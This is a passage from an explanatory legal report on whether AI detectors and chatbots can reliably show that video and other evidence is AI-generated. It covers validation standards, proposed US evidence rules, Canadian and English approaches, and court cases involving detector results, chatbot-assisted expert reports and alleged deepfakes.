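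### What forensic laboratories have to show

Forensic bodies expect laboratories to do much of this work before they report on their first case. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires them to validate methods they have developed or use outside their intended scope. Laboratories must also compare their performance with that of other laboratories where possible, for example through proficiency tests, in which examiners judge samples whose origin only the organiser knows.

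The Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales sets out the steps for testing a method in a statutory *Code of Practice*. The laboratory first defines what users of the result need and assesses what could go wrong. It then sets its acceptance criteria, tests the method on material that represents real cases, and reports whether the method met them. Setting the criteria beforehand stops a laboratory from deciding afterwards that whatever error rate it found is good enough.

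The requirement to test a method on material like that in the case matters a great deal for video. The seven trained detectors that Liang and colleagues tested averaged close to chance on crisis footage, although they had done much better on public collections. A laboratory that had validated one of them only on the public collections would have given the court a badly misleading error rate.

Chatbots pose a further problem because nobody can fully explain how they reach a verdict. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology addressed a similar problem with methods such as fingerprint and firearm comparison, which depend partly on an examiner's judgement. It called for "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge many samples of known origin and researchers count the errors without analysing how each examiner reached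 an answer. Most experiments on chatbots as detectors already take this form, so the lack of an explanation does not rule chatbots out in principle. But courts still lack a black-box study that tests the chatbot version used in the case on the kind of material in dispute.

An expert also has to report a validated tool's result to the court in the right form. Under the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), the expert should give a likelihood ratio for the findings, not the probability that the video is fake ("92% likely AI-generated"). That probability also depends on other evidence, such as the colleague's testimony, which is for the court to weigh.

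On the guideline's example scale for putting likelihood ratios into words, ratios from 2 to 10 give "weak support" and those from 10 to 100 give "moderate support". A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items has a ratio of 90, so even this good result would count only as moderate support. The rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro on crisis footage give a ratio of about 2, at the bottom of the scale.

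Few parties can get this kind of analysis. Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) reported a shortage of forensic analysts to check suspected fakes. The shortage will tempt lawyers to offer a chatbot's answer on its own.

### Proposed Rule 707 on AI output without an expert

The worker's lawyer might try to avoid Rule 702 by having an assistant, rather than an expert, testify only that she had uploaded the video and printed the chatbot's reply. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply in this situation. The committee gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

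The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, in the Texas Law Review, gives the text the committee published for comment in August 2025. The proposed rule applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A court could admit such evidence only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702. The rule exempted the "output of simple scientific instruments".

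The committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Furman reports that most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns for free enterprise, pointed out that the term would cover an ordinary computer printout (WLF, 2026).

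The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The revised version has these parts:

| Part | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Scope | Products of artificial intelligence that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a witness |
| Requirements | The output must help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect their reliable application to the case |
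| Proof | The party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In "exceptional circumstances" the court may rely on other proof |
| Notice | The party must give its opponent reasonable notice and a fair chance to respond |
| Exception | Facts that a court may accept without proof |
| Definition | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set |

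The committee's draft note adds that judges should consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. They should also consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. The assistant's printout of "92%" would fail nearly all of these tests. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the result, although validation studies showing a low error rate can overcome that problem, which is close to the reasoning behind black-box studies.

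Critics disagree about whether the rule would keep bad evidence out or let it in. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the published text would "open the door to more unreliable testimony" because it described a way to offer AI output without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's answer is persuasive about current law, and the revision also meets much of the objection by normally requiring an expert.

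Another objection is that Rule 707 is redundant. The American Bar Association argued that existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). A witness in the January 2026 hearings searched the case law and found no example of a party offering a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, however, told the committee that parties already offer AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts may be right, because the witness searched only for generative AI in written rulings. Rule 707 also covers older tools such as facial recognition, and many rulings on evidence never appear in writing.

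At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee put off publishing the revised text for comment so that it could hear from technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the rule, in any form, was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

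### Judges and jurors as detectors

Without a tool's result or expert testimony, jurors have to judge the video themselves. A study by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University suggests that they would do it badly. The researchers asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated, according to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

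The participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance overall. They were at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. They tended to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine, and to dismiss genuine video and text as fabricated. Legal training did not help. Participants were most confident about the medium they judged worst. The test lowered their confidence, but the drop had little to do with how well each person had done.

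The large number of participants makes the averages precise for these 28 items, but 28 items, or about seven per medium if the researchers divided them evenly, are a small sample of the evidence that courts see. Scores can fall below chance when the fakes are unusually convincing or the genuine items look odd. Adults did far better on the portraits in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, so people's accuracy depends on the material. Jurors, unlike participants in a classification test, also hear testimony about where a video came from.

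The finding about legal training is more troubling, because the federal rules rely on judges to screen evidence. If judges are no better than anyone else at telling real video from fake by eye, they need another method. The tendency to reject genuine video is a particular danger in the warehouse case, where it would favour a worker who falsely claimed that a real recording was fake.

### Draft Rule 901(c) on suspected fabrications

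The committee has a second draft, Rule 901(c), for items that one party offers as genuine and the other calls AI-made. The accuser would have to present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". The judge would then admit the item only if the party offering it showed that it was more likely than not authentic. The accuser would normally have to give notice before the trial.

The second step would greatly change the employer's position, because the colleague's testimony, which gets the video admitted today, would need support from the original file, the phone or other records. According to the draft note, a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at that point, since such a person may sincerely believe that a convincing fake is real.

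Other versions assign the burdens differently. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, proposed an earlier Rule 901(c), which NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025) describes. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose a third version.

| Proposal | What the accuser must show | What the other party must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Grossman | The item is more likely than not fabricated or altered | Its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect |
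| Committee's working draft | Enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it | It is more likely than not authentic |
| Wang, Cerrone and Sevier | A specific basis for believing that AI generated or materially altered it | It is more likely than not authentic |

Grimm and Grossman's version is the hardest for an accuser to satisfy. Someone who has only a compressed copy of a fake could rarely prove that AI probably made it, and even that proof would not necessarily keep the fake out of evidence. The version by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier is the easiest for a victim of a fake to use, but also the easiest for a liar to use against genuine evidence. The committee's draft falls between the two.

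None of this settles whether a chatbot's "92%" would be enough to start an inquiry. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has suggested eight kinds of fact that could support an accusation: missing or odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits or compression traces, the absence of the original file, gaps in the chain of custody, glitches in the sound or its synchronisation, the other party's known use of generative AI, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. The list does not include a detector's verdict, and Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the item. The worker's lawyer would therefore do better to request the phone, which may hold the original file and its metadata, than to ask a chatbot.

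A judge could still use a detector's report later, when deciding whether the video is more likely than not authentic. The rules of evidence, except those on privilege, don't bind judges when they decide admissibility, so the judge could read the report even if the jury never hears it. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier recommend technical screening as a routine part of that inquiry, along with checks on origin and custody, provided that no single tool's result is decisive.

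### What OpenAI and Meta told the committee

The committee heard from a panel on deepfakes in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she did not believe a scientific method of detecting them would exist in the future. She also thought watermarks are not a universal check because companies use different systems, and she expects these systems to improve but never to be fully reliable. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish media made by recent models from authentic material.

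Both work on labelling AI media, so they know the subject well but also have a professional reason to favour labels over detection. Anderson's forecast is also uncertain. In the tests on portraits, newer chatbots have beaten older ones, but images from newer generators have often been harder to catch, and nobody knows whether detectors or generators will be ahead in five years. Still, a lawyer who offers ChatGPT's opinion of a picture in court today can expect the other side to quote Anderson, OpenAI's own counsel, on whether such detection has a future.

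### The arguments for waiting

The committee has not approved draft Rule 901(c) or published it for comment. It is waiting mainly because few courts have faced the problem. In early 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and the judges of two specialist courts. Of the 931 who replied, 15 said that a party had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, and most of those 15 had seen this happen only once.

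Existing rules may also be adequate. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, argued in 2020 that courts already had sufficient tools to deal with deepfakes, and still holds that view, according to Starling Lab (2026). The survey offers some support for her view. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from it that a bare claim of "deepfake" would already fail in most federal courtrooms, which is the first thing the new rule is meant to ensure. Judges can also use Rule 403, on confusing or prejudicial evidence, to stop a lawyer from arguing that nobody can trust any video. A lawyer who argues this is trying to exploit the liar's dividend, the advantage that the existence of convincing fakes gives to people who call genuine evidence fake.

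But the survey counted only challenges, so it would have missed any fake that nobody suspected. Brinsa describes a federal indictment in Texas that rested partly on an informant's fabricated recordings. The rule-makers learned of it only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response, and nobody has established whether AI was involved. The survey also left out state courts, which handle most family disputes, and a Virginia judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

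The committee's compromise is to perfect a draft rule and keep it in reserve. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* describes the aim as rapid implementation if problems arise. That may be optimistic, because although a finished draft saves drafting time, it would still need public comment and several further approvals, and Rule 707 shows how long those can take. In the meantime, judges would have to rely on Rule 901(a). The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have jointly published two bench cards, short guides for use in court, which give state judges some informal help (Thomson Reuters).

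### Canada

In 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council issued non-binding guidance, rather than new rules, explaining how existing law applies to suspected fakes. The lawyer Kyla Lee summarises it in detail in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026).

The Council considers current commercial detectors useful for screening but not reliable enough to settle whether something is real, especially high-quality video. A judge may treat a detector's result only as an aid, and a party that relies on one should have an expert explain the method and its error rates. The worker's lawyer would therefore face much the same demands in Toronto as under Rule 702. The Council also cautions judges against relying on their own eyes, because the flaws that expose a fake today may disappear.

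It asks judges to consider three questions separately: whether there is evidence that an item is what a party claims, whether anyone can reasonably rely on it, and how much weight it deserves alongside the other evidence. There can be evidence that a video is what a party claims even if it deserves little weight. Judges should also listen for statements such as "I received this video from another person", which show that a witness has a file but not that they can vouch for its content. Someone who calls an item fake must also give a reason, such as unexplained edits, a missing original or a motive to fabricate.

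Canadian legislation is less demanding than this advice. Kelly Friedman, a litigator interviewed in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026), says the Canada Evidence Act presumes that an electronic record is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. Many deepfakes would pass this test, since a phone stores a fake video as faithfully as a real one. The Council also notes that logs and storage records can show that nobody changed a file after saving it, but not that the scene was real. However, its guidance can't change the statute.

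*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to have the text in November 2026.

### England and Wales

English law has no special rule for deepfakes or detectors. In a criminal trial, a party that offers a recording must produce some initial evidence that it is authentic, and the jury then decides whether it is, much as under Rule 901(a). In a civil case, a party who receives a document, including a video, through disclosure is taken to accept that it is authentic unless they give notice that the other side must prove it at trial. If the warehouse case were in an English court, the worker's lawyer could lose the argument by missing the deadline for that notice.

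A tool's verdict would normally be presented as expert evidence. The Criminal Practice Directions give judges a list of factors similar to those in Daubert, including the quality of the data, the validity of the methods, whether the expert properly accounted for the margin of uncertainty, whether other experts have reviewed the material, and whether the expert followed established practice. In civil cases, a party needs the court's permission to call an expert. Criminal and civil courts may also consider a failure to follow the Forensic Science Regulator's Code, so an expert whose laboratory skipped validation could be questioned about it in the witness box.

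English judges have been wary of likelihood ratios that lack good data. In *R v T* (2010), a murder case involving a shoe print, the Court of Appeal criticised an expert for using a formula without a firm statistical basis for the numbers. An expert who reported a likelihood ratio for a video detector would have to show the test results behind it, and a chatbot's own percentage could not replace those results.

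The courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. After the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of sub-postmasters, the Ministry of Justice asked in January 2025 whether this presumption should change. Even if it stays, it should not help the worker's lawyer, because a chatbot can work exactly as its makers intended and still be wrong about a video.

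The October 2025 edition of the judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* says that courts have always had to handle forgeries and that judges should be alert to deepfakes. Unlike the Canadian guidance, it does not explain what a party must prove about a detector before relying on its result.

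## What courts have done with detector results and claims of fakery

Lawyers have begun to cite detector results, expert witnesses have used chatbots in their reports, and both sides have called exhibits fake. In the best-documented cases, detection software has not settled whether an exhibit was genuine. Judges have relied more on witnesses, a recording's history, and flaws they could see or hear themselves.

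### Pangram in a Texas voting case

In autumn 2026, federal prosecutors in the Northern District of Texas ran several defence filings through the AI detector Pangram and submitted the results as exhibits (Koebler, 2026, *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys*). They told the court that the case had "turned into defense by ChatGPT" and that they were limiting the effort they put into their replies. The defendant, Khalwinder Bhengura, was an Indian citizen who had registered to vote after stating that he was American. His lawyers called it a misunderstanding, but in October a jury convicted him on two of three counts.

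Pangram's results were mixed and did not show that AI had written the filings in full. The prosecutors replied that most of the unflagged text was quoted from evidence and earlier rulings, so almost nothing of substance came from a human on the defence team. They were partly right, because a brief that is one-third quotation will never score 100%, even if a model wrote all the rest. But a detector of AI wording can't show who thought of the arguments, so Pangram's results neither support nor refute the claim by Nicole Knox, one of the defence lawyers, that AI "could have never come up with our argument".

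The exhibits also added little to what the court already knew. The district requires lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI, and some of the filings stated that an AI tool had helped prepare them. A detector's result would matter more if a lawyer had denied using AI.

Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), which summarises Koebler's reporting, includes the defence's reply. Mario Herrera, Knox's co-counsel, said that he had prepared for trial in four days while the lead attorney was in hospital, and that he had reviewed and edited everything the AI tools produced. He objected that Pangram can't determine who wrote a document or whether its law is correct, and said the prosecutors had not identified any false citations. He is right that a flag doesn't show whether a legal argument is correct. But his objection about authorship goes too far, because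 Pangram has rarely flagged human writing in large tests, although those tests mostly used other kinds of text.

Judge Mark Pittman agreed with the prosecutors about the quality of the filings and criticised the defence for "superficially persuasive but fundamentally meritless arguments" that he considered clearly AI-generated. The passages Koebler quotes don't mention Pangram, and the lawyers' disclosures gave the judge another reason to conclude that they had used AI. His rebuke is therefore not a ruling that Pangram's results are reliable.

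Legal writing is hard for detectors to classify because it has a narrow vocabulary and repeats standard phrases. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a test on filings that almost certainly involved AI because they cited invented cases. The detectors Pangram and EditLens either missed the AI text or needed extensive tuning. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints filed in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026.

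The Stanford researchers calibrated the detectors on filings from before ChatGPT, then estimated that more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints showed signs of AI-assisted drafting. That estimate applies to the whole group and doesn't prove anything about a particular complaint. Lawyers who leave invented cases in a filing may also edit less than others, so the test may not show how well detectors work on carefully revised briefs. The Texas prosecutors' exhibit would have been stronger if they had also run Pangram on briefs the same lawyers wrote before 2022. If Pangram had flagged those too, its results on the new ones would have meant little.

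### Chatbots inside expert reports

Expert witnesses have also used chatbots in their own work. The best-known ruling on this, *Matter of Weber*, concerned a sum of money, but its reasoning would also apply to a chatbot's answer about whether a photograph is AI-made.

Owen Weber, the beneficiary of a New York family trust, argued that his aunt, the trustee, should have sold a property in the Bahamas years earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming that $250,000 had gone into an index fund at the end of 2004, and checked his calculations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. The Saratoga County Surrogate's Court wrote in *In re Weber* (2024) that Ranson could not remember what he had typed into Copilot, name its sources or explain how it worked.

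The court then asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in the fund on 31 December 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021.

| Computer | Copilot's answer |
|---|---|
| First | $949,070.97 |
| Second | $948,209.63 |
| Third | a little more than $951,000 |

The three answers differed by only about 0.3%, but the court held that any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence. The concern is reasonable because the question has one right answer. But three identical answers would not have shown that the figure was correct, and the court did not report calculating it another way.

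A judge could run the same experiment on a chatbot's verdict about a picture. A changed answer would switch from "AI" to "real" rather than shift by a fraction of a percent.

The court also asked Copilot whether it was reliable. Copilot answered "you bet", but added that experts should verify its calculations before anyone used them in court. The court inferred that Copilot's developers recognised the need for human supervision. Those answers, like a chatbot's stated confidence, are weak evidence of whether it is reliable.

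Ranson insisted that experts in his field generally accept the use of AI to draft reports, but he could not name a publication that supported this. The court contrasted his evidence with *People v. Wakefield*, in which New York's highest court allowed the results of DNA software in 2022. In that case, experts had explained the software's formulas at a full hearing under the Frye standard, and journals had published peer-reviewed articles on the method. The comparison suggests that a party relying on an AI detector would need to supply similar evidence.

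The court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should go through a Frye hearing. It defined AI to include any technology that uses machine learning to simulate human intelligence, which would probably cover a trained detector's score as well as a chatbot's reply. But the decision comes from a county-level court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

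Weber lost mainly for reasons other than Copilot. The court had already rejected Ranson's damages figures because he started the calculation more than three years too early, left out the property's actual sale for $485,000, and skipped the standard analysis in his field as too expensive. Goldman argues in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report* that the court needed no special rule for AI. An expert who uses a spreadsheet already has to let the other side check it, and the same duty covers a chatbot's prompts. This argument is persuasive for a calculation that someone can redo by hand. But a chatbot's verdict on a video has no working to check, so the party would need test results as well as the prompt.

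A federal court in New York reached a different result in 2025. A man sued the retailer Harbor Freight after the head of an axe came off its handle and injured his face. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (2025) reports that the court refused to exclude testimony from his expert, who had used ChatGPT to confirm a proposed safer design. Both experts used a chatbot to check their work, so the two rulings don't clearly separate permitted uses from forbidden ones, though engineers can also test an axe design without a chatbot.

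An expert witness's chatbot prompts can do more damage than the chatbot's answers. In January 2020, an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Homeowners sued several companies. They accused one of them, 3M, of failing to service the factory's gas detectors properly. Koebler (2026) reports in *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’* that 3M's expert used ChatGPT to write significant parts of his report. In prompts that came out during the case, he asked for "an exceptional expert witness report" and told ChatGPT to show that 3M was "0% at fault".

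3M tried to have its own expert disqualified, but the homeowners' lawyers called him to testify about his use of AI, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). The jury returned a $61.5 million verdict against 3M, but nobody can tell how much his AI prompts contributed, because the jurors also had to consider the gas detectors. CBS News appears to have covered the same trial in September 2026.

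A lawyer who types "show that this video is fake" creates the same problem. The other side may obtain the prompt, and the answer will look as if the lawyer requested it. Under the Canadian Judicial Council's guidance, as Lee summarises it, a report written with AI's help is the evidence of the person who adopts it. That person should be able to explain the factual basis for each statement and separate their own knowledge from what the software wrote.

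### Exhibits that turned out to be fake

Disputes over whether a recording is real have ended in very different ways.

| Case | Recording | What happened | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, California, 2025 | Plaintiffs' video of a witness | Judge dismissed the case | Visible and audible flaws |
| Federal indictment in Texas | Informant's audiovisual material | Government dropped the charges | Unknown |
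| *R. v. Medow*, Ontario, 2025 | Police body camera and car camera | Judge rejected the claim of tampering | No evidence of tampering |
| *Matter of M.S.*, New York, 2026 | Clips from a hacked home camera | Top court ruled the clips inadmissible | Too little evidence that the events were real |

In *Mendones*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, the judge noticed that the witness in one video had a flat voice and a blurred face, and kept repeating the same expressions. On 9 September 2025, she found that the testimony was a deepfake and threw out the case using terminating sanctions, a penalty that ends a lawsuit because of a party's misconduct. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes it as one of the first known cases of someone deliberately using a deepfake in court. The case shows that a judge can sometimes catch a poor fake by eye, but a better generator would have left fewer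 flaws to notice.

In the Texas case, the government later had the indictment dismissed and gave no reason on the docket. Brinsa reports that the fabrication became public only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. He found no sign in the public record that a forensic examination had detected it.

Nobody has established that the Texas informant used generative AI. The recordings could have been staged by actors or cut together with ordinary editing software. An accurate AI detector would then have correctly classified them as not AI-made, and a court would have been wrong to treat that result as proof that they were authentic.

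A document can be AI-made and still be useful evidence. In *Breton v. Ministry of Health and Social Services* (2025), Quebec's information commission accepted some AI-generated documents, partly because other source documents supported them. According to *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* (Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson, 2026), the commission acknowledged that AI-generated evidence can mislead courts, but it also relied on the looser rules of evidence in administrative law.

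Prosecutors sometimes have to prove that an item is fake. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, reports that a jury acquitted an influencer in the state's first deepfake prosecution, and links the case to the difficulty of proving that something is AI-generated. Juries don't give reasons, so the acquittal doesn't establish that the material was genuine. Even when a good detector flags an item as fake, there can be too much doubt for a criminal conviction.

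### The liar's dividend

Someone caught on a genuine recording can lead a judge or jury to doubt it without producing a fake or proving that one exists. This advantage, known as the liar's dividend, grows as fakes improve and more people hear about them.

A bare denial is weak evidence because both honest and dishonest people have a reason to make it. Suppose everyone incriminated by a fake recording calls it fake, and so do half of those incriminated by a genuine one. A denial is then twice as likely when the recording is fake, which raises a 2% chance of fakery to only about 4%. An innocent person's denial becomes weaker evidence as more guilty people use the same defence.

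In *R. v. Medow*, the accused faced charges that included impersonating a police officer and assaulting one during a traffic stop. According to CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026), the officer's body camera and the camera in his car both recorded the whole encounter. The accused suggested that the footage was altered or a deepfake, part of a police conspiracy to frame him.

Justice Brock Jones accepted that realistic deepfakes are widespread and can deceive people, but declined to infer that anyone had altered the footage to incriminate the accused. No evidence supported the claim, and it was implausible because a forger would have had to alter two recordings from different angles so that they matched. A detector's result would have added little, since a result of "real" would not have ruled out a forgery made with good enough software.

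However, Merminod and colleagues quote Jones's warning that courts must ensure that the hearing on whether digital evidence is authentic "is not rendered meaningless" as fakes become more convincing. According to Lee, the court in *R. v. Cheng*, also from Ontario in 2025, agreed that it should consider carefully how much weight to give the exhibits because electronic records might have been manipulated. In *R. v. Aslami*, a 2021 Ontario Court of Appeal decision, Justice Nordheimer wrote that some digital evidence may need an expert to authenticate it, because there are "too many ways" to make it look like something else.

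Some early uses of the deepfake defence in American courts came in the prosecutions that followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The lawyers Ferraro and Gurney describe one defendant, Joshua Doolin, who challenged a publicly available video by warning about deepfakes. The government did not dispute that the technology exists, but pointed to distinctive details that matched footage from Capitol surveillance cameras and police body cameras. It argued that any remaining doubt affected how much weight the jury should give the video, not whether the jury could see it. The court had not ruled when Ferraro and Gurney wrote. They also discuss another defendant, Guy Reffitt, whom a jury convicted on five counts.

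Prosecutors in the Capitol cases often had many recordings of the same moment, from security cameras, police, journalists and bystanders, which they synchronised into timelines. ILTA, a legal technology association, argues that a claim of fakery quickly loses credibility when dozens of independent videos show the same person in the same place. But ten copies of one clip on social media count as only one recording, and most disputes, such as the warehouse worker's, involve far fewer cameras than the Capitol did.

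### A recording that nobody proved fake

*Matter of M.S.*, which New York's highest court decided in 2026, shows how the possibility of a deepfake can affect evidence that nobody has shown to be fake. The case was about whether a mother had failed to protect her 14-year-old daughter from sexual abuse by the mother's live-in boyfriend. The main evidence was video from a hacked security camera in the home. Investigators did not find the clips on any of the family's devices, according to Lexipol, a police training company.

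An FBI agent had found the clips on a suspect's computer. According to the law firm Pryor Cashman, the agent identified the boyfriend and alerted local police, who photographed the living room and found that it appeared to match the one in the clips. The Family Court admitted the clips and ruled against the mother. An appeals court agreed, holding that any uncertainty about the clips' authenticity affected how much weight they deserved, not whether they could be admitted.

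The highest court reversed that decision. According to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (2026), the majority held that the party offering a video must show that the events in it are real, and that matching some of its features to real life is not enough. The majority did not find that the clips were false, and it left open whether other testimony could have authenticated them.

The majority's point about matching features is sound. The living room is good evidence that nobody invented the whole scene, because a stranger would be unlikely to get the furniture right. But it does little to rule out that someone altered real footage from the hacked camera, because an altered video would show the same room. The court needed evidence about the people and actions in the clips, or about what had happened to the files between the camera and the suspect's computer.

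Two judges strongly disagreed. One, Judge Troutman, objected that nobody had raised deepfakes in the Family Court and that no evidence there suggested one. Her objection is strong, because a party can hardly prepare an answer to a challenge nobody has made. The draft federal rule on deepfakes would avoid this problem by requiring the accuser to present evidence of fabrication first. But these clips came from the computer of a suspect who had no right to them, which is a good reason to ask about their history even if nobody mentions AI.

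Excluding genuine footage in such a case can do great harm, since a court may then be unable to protect a child. But a chatbot's assurance that the footage was real would not have resolved the majority's concern, because GPT-5.5 called nearly every clip in the crisis-footage test real, including the fakes. Records from the camera company, or testimony from an examiner who had traced the files, would have addressed that concern much more directly.
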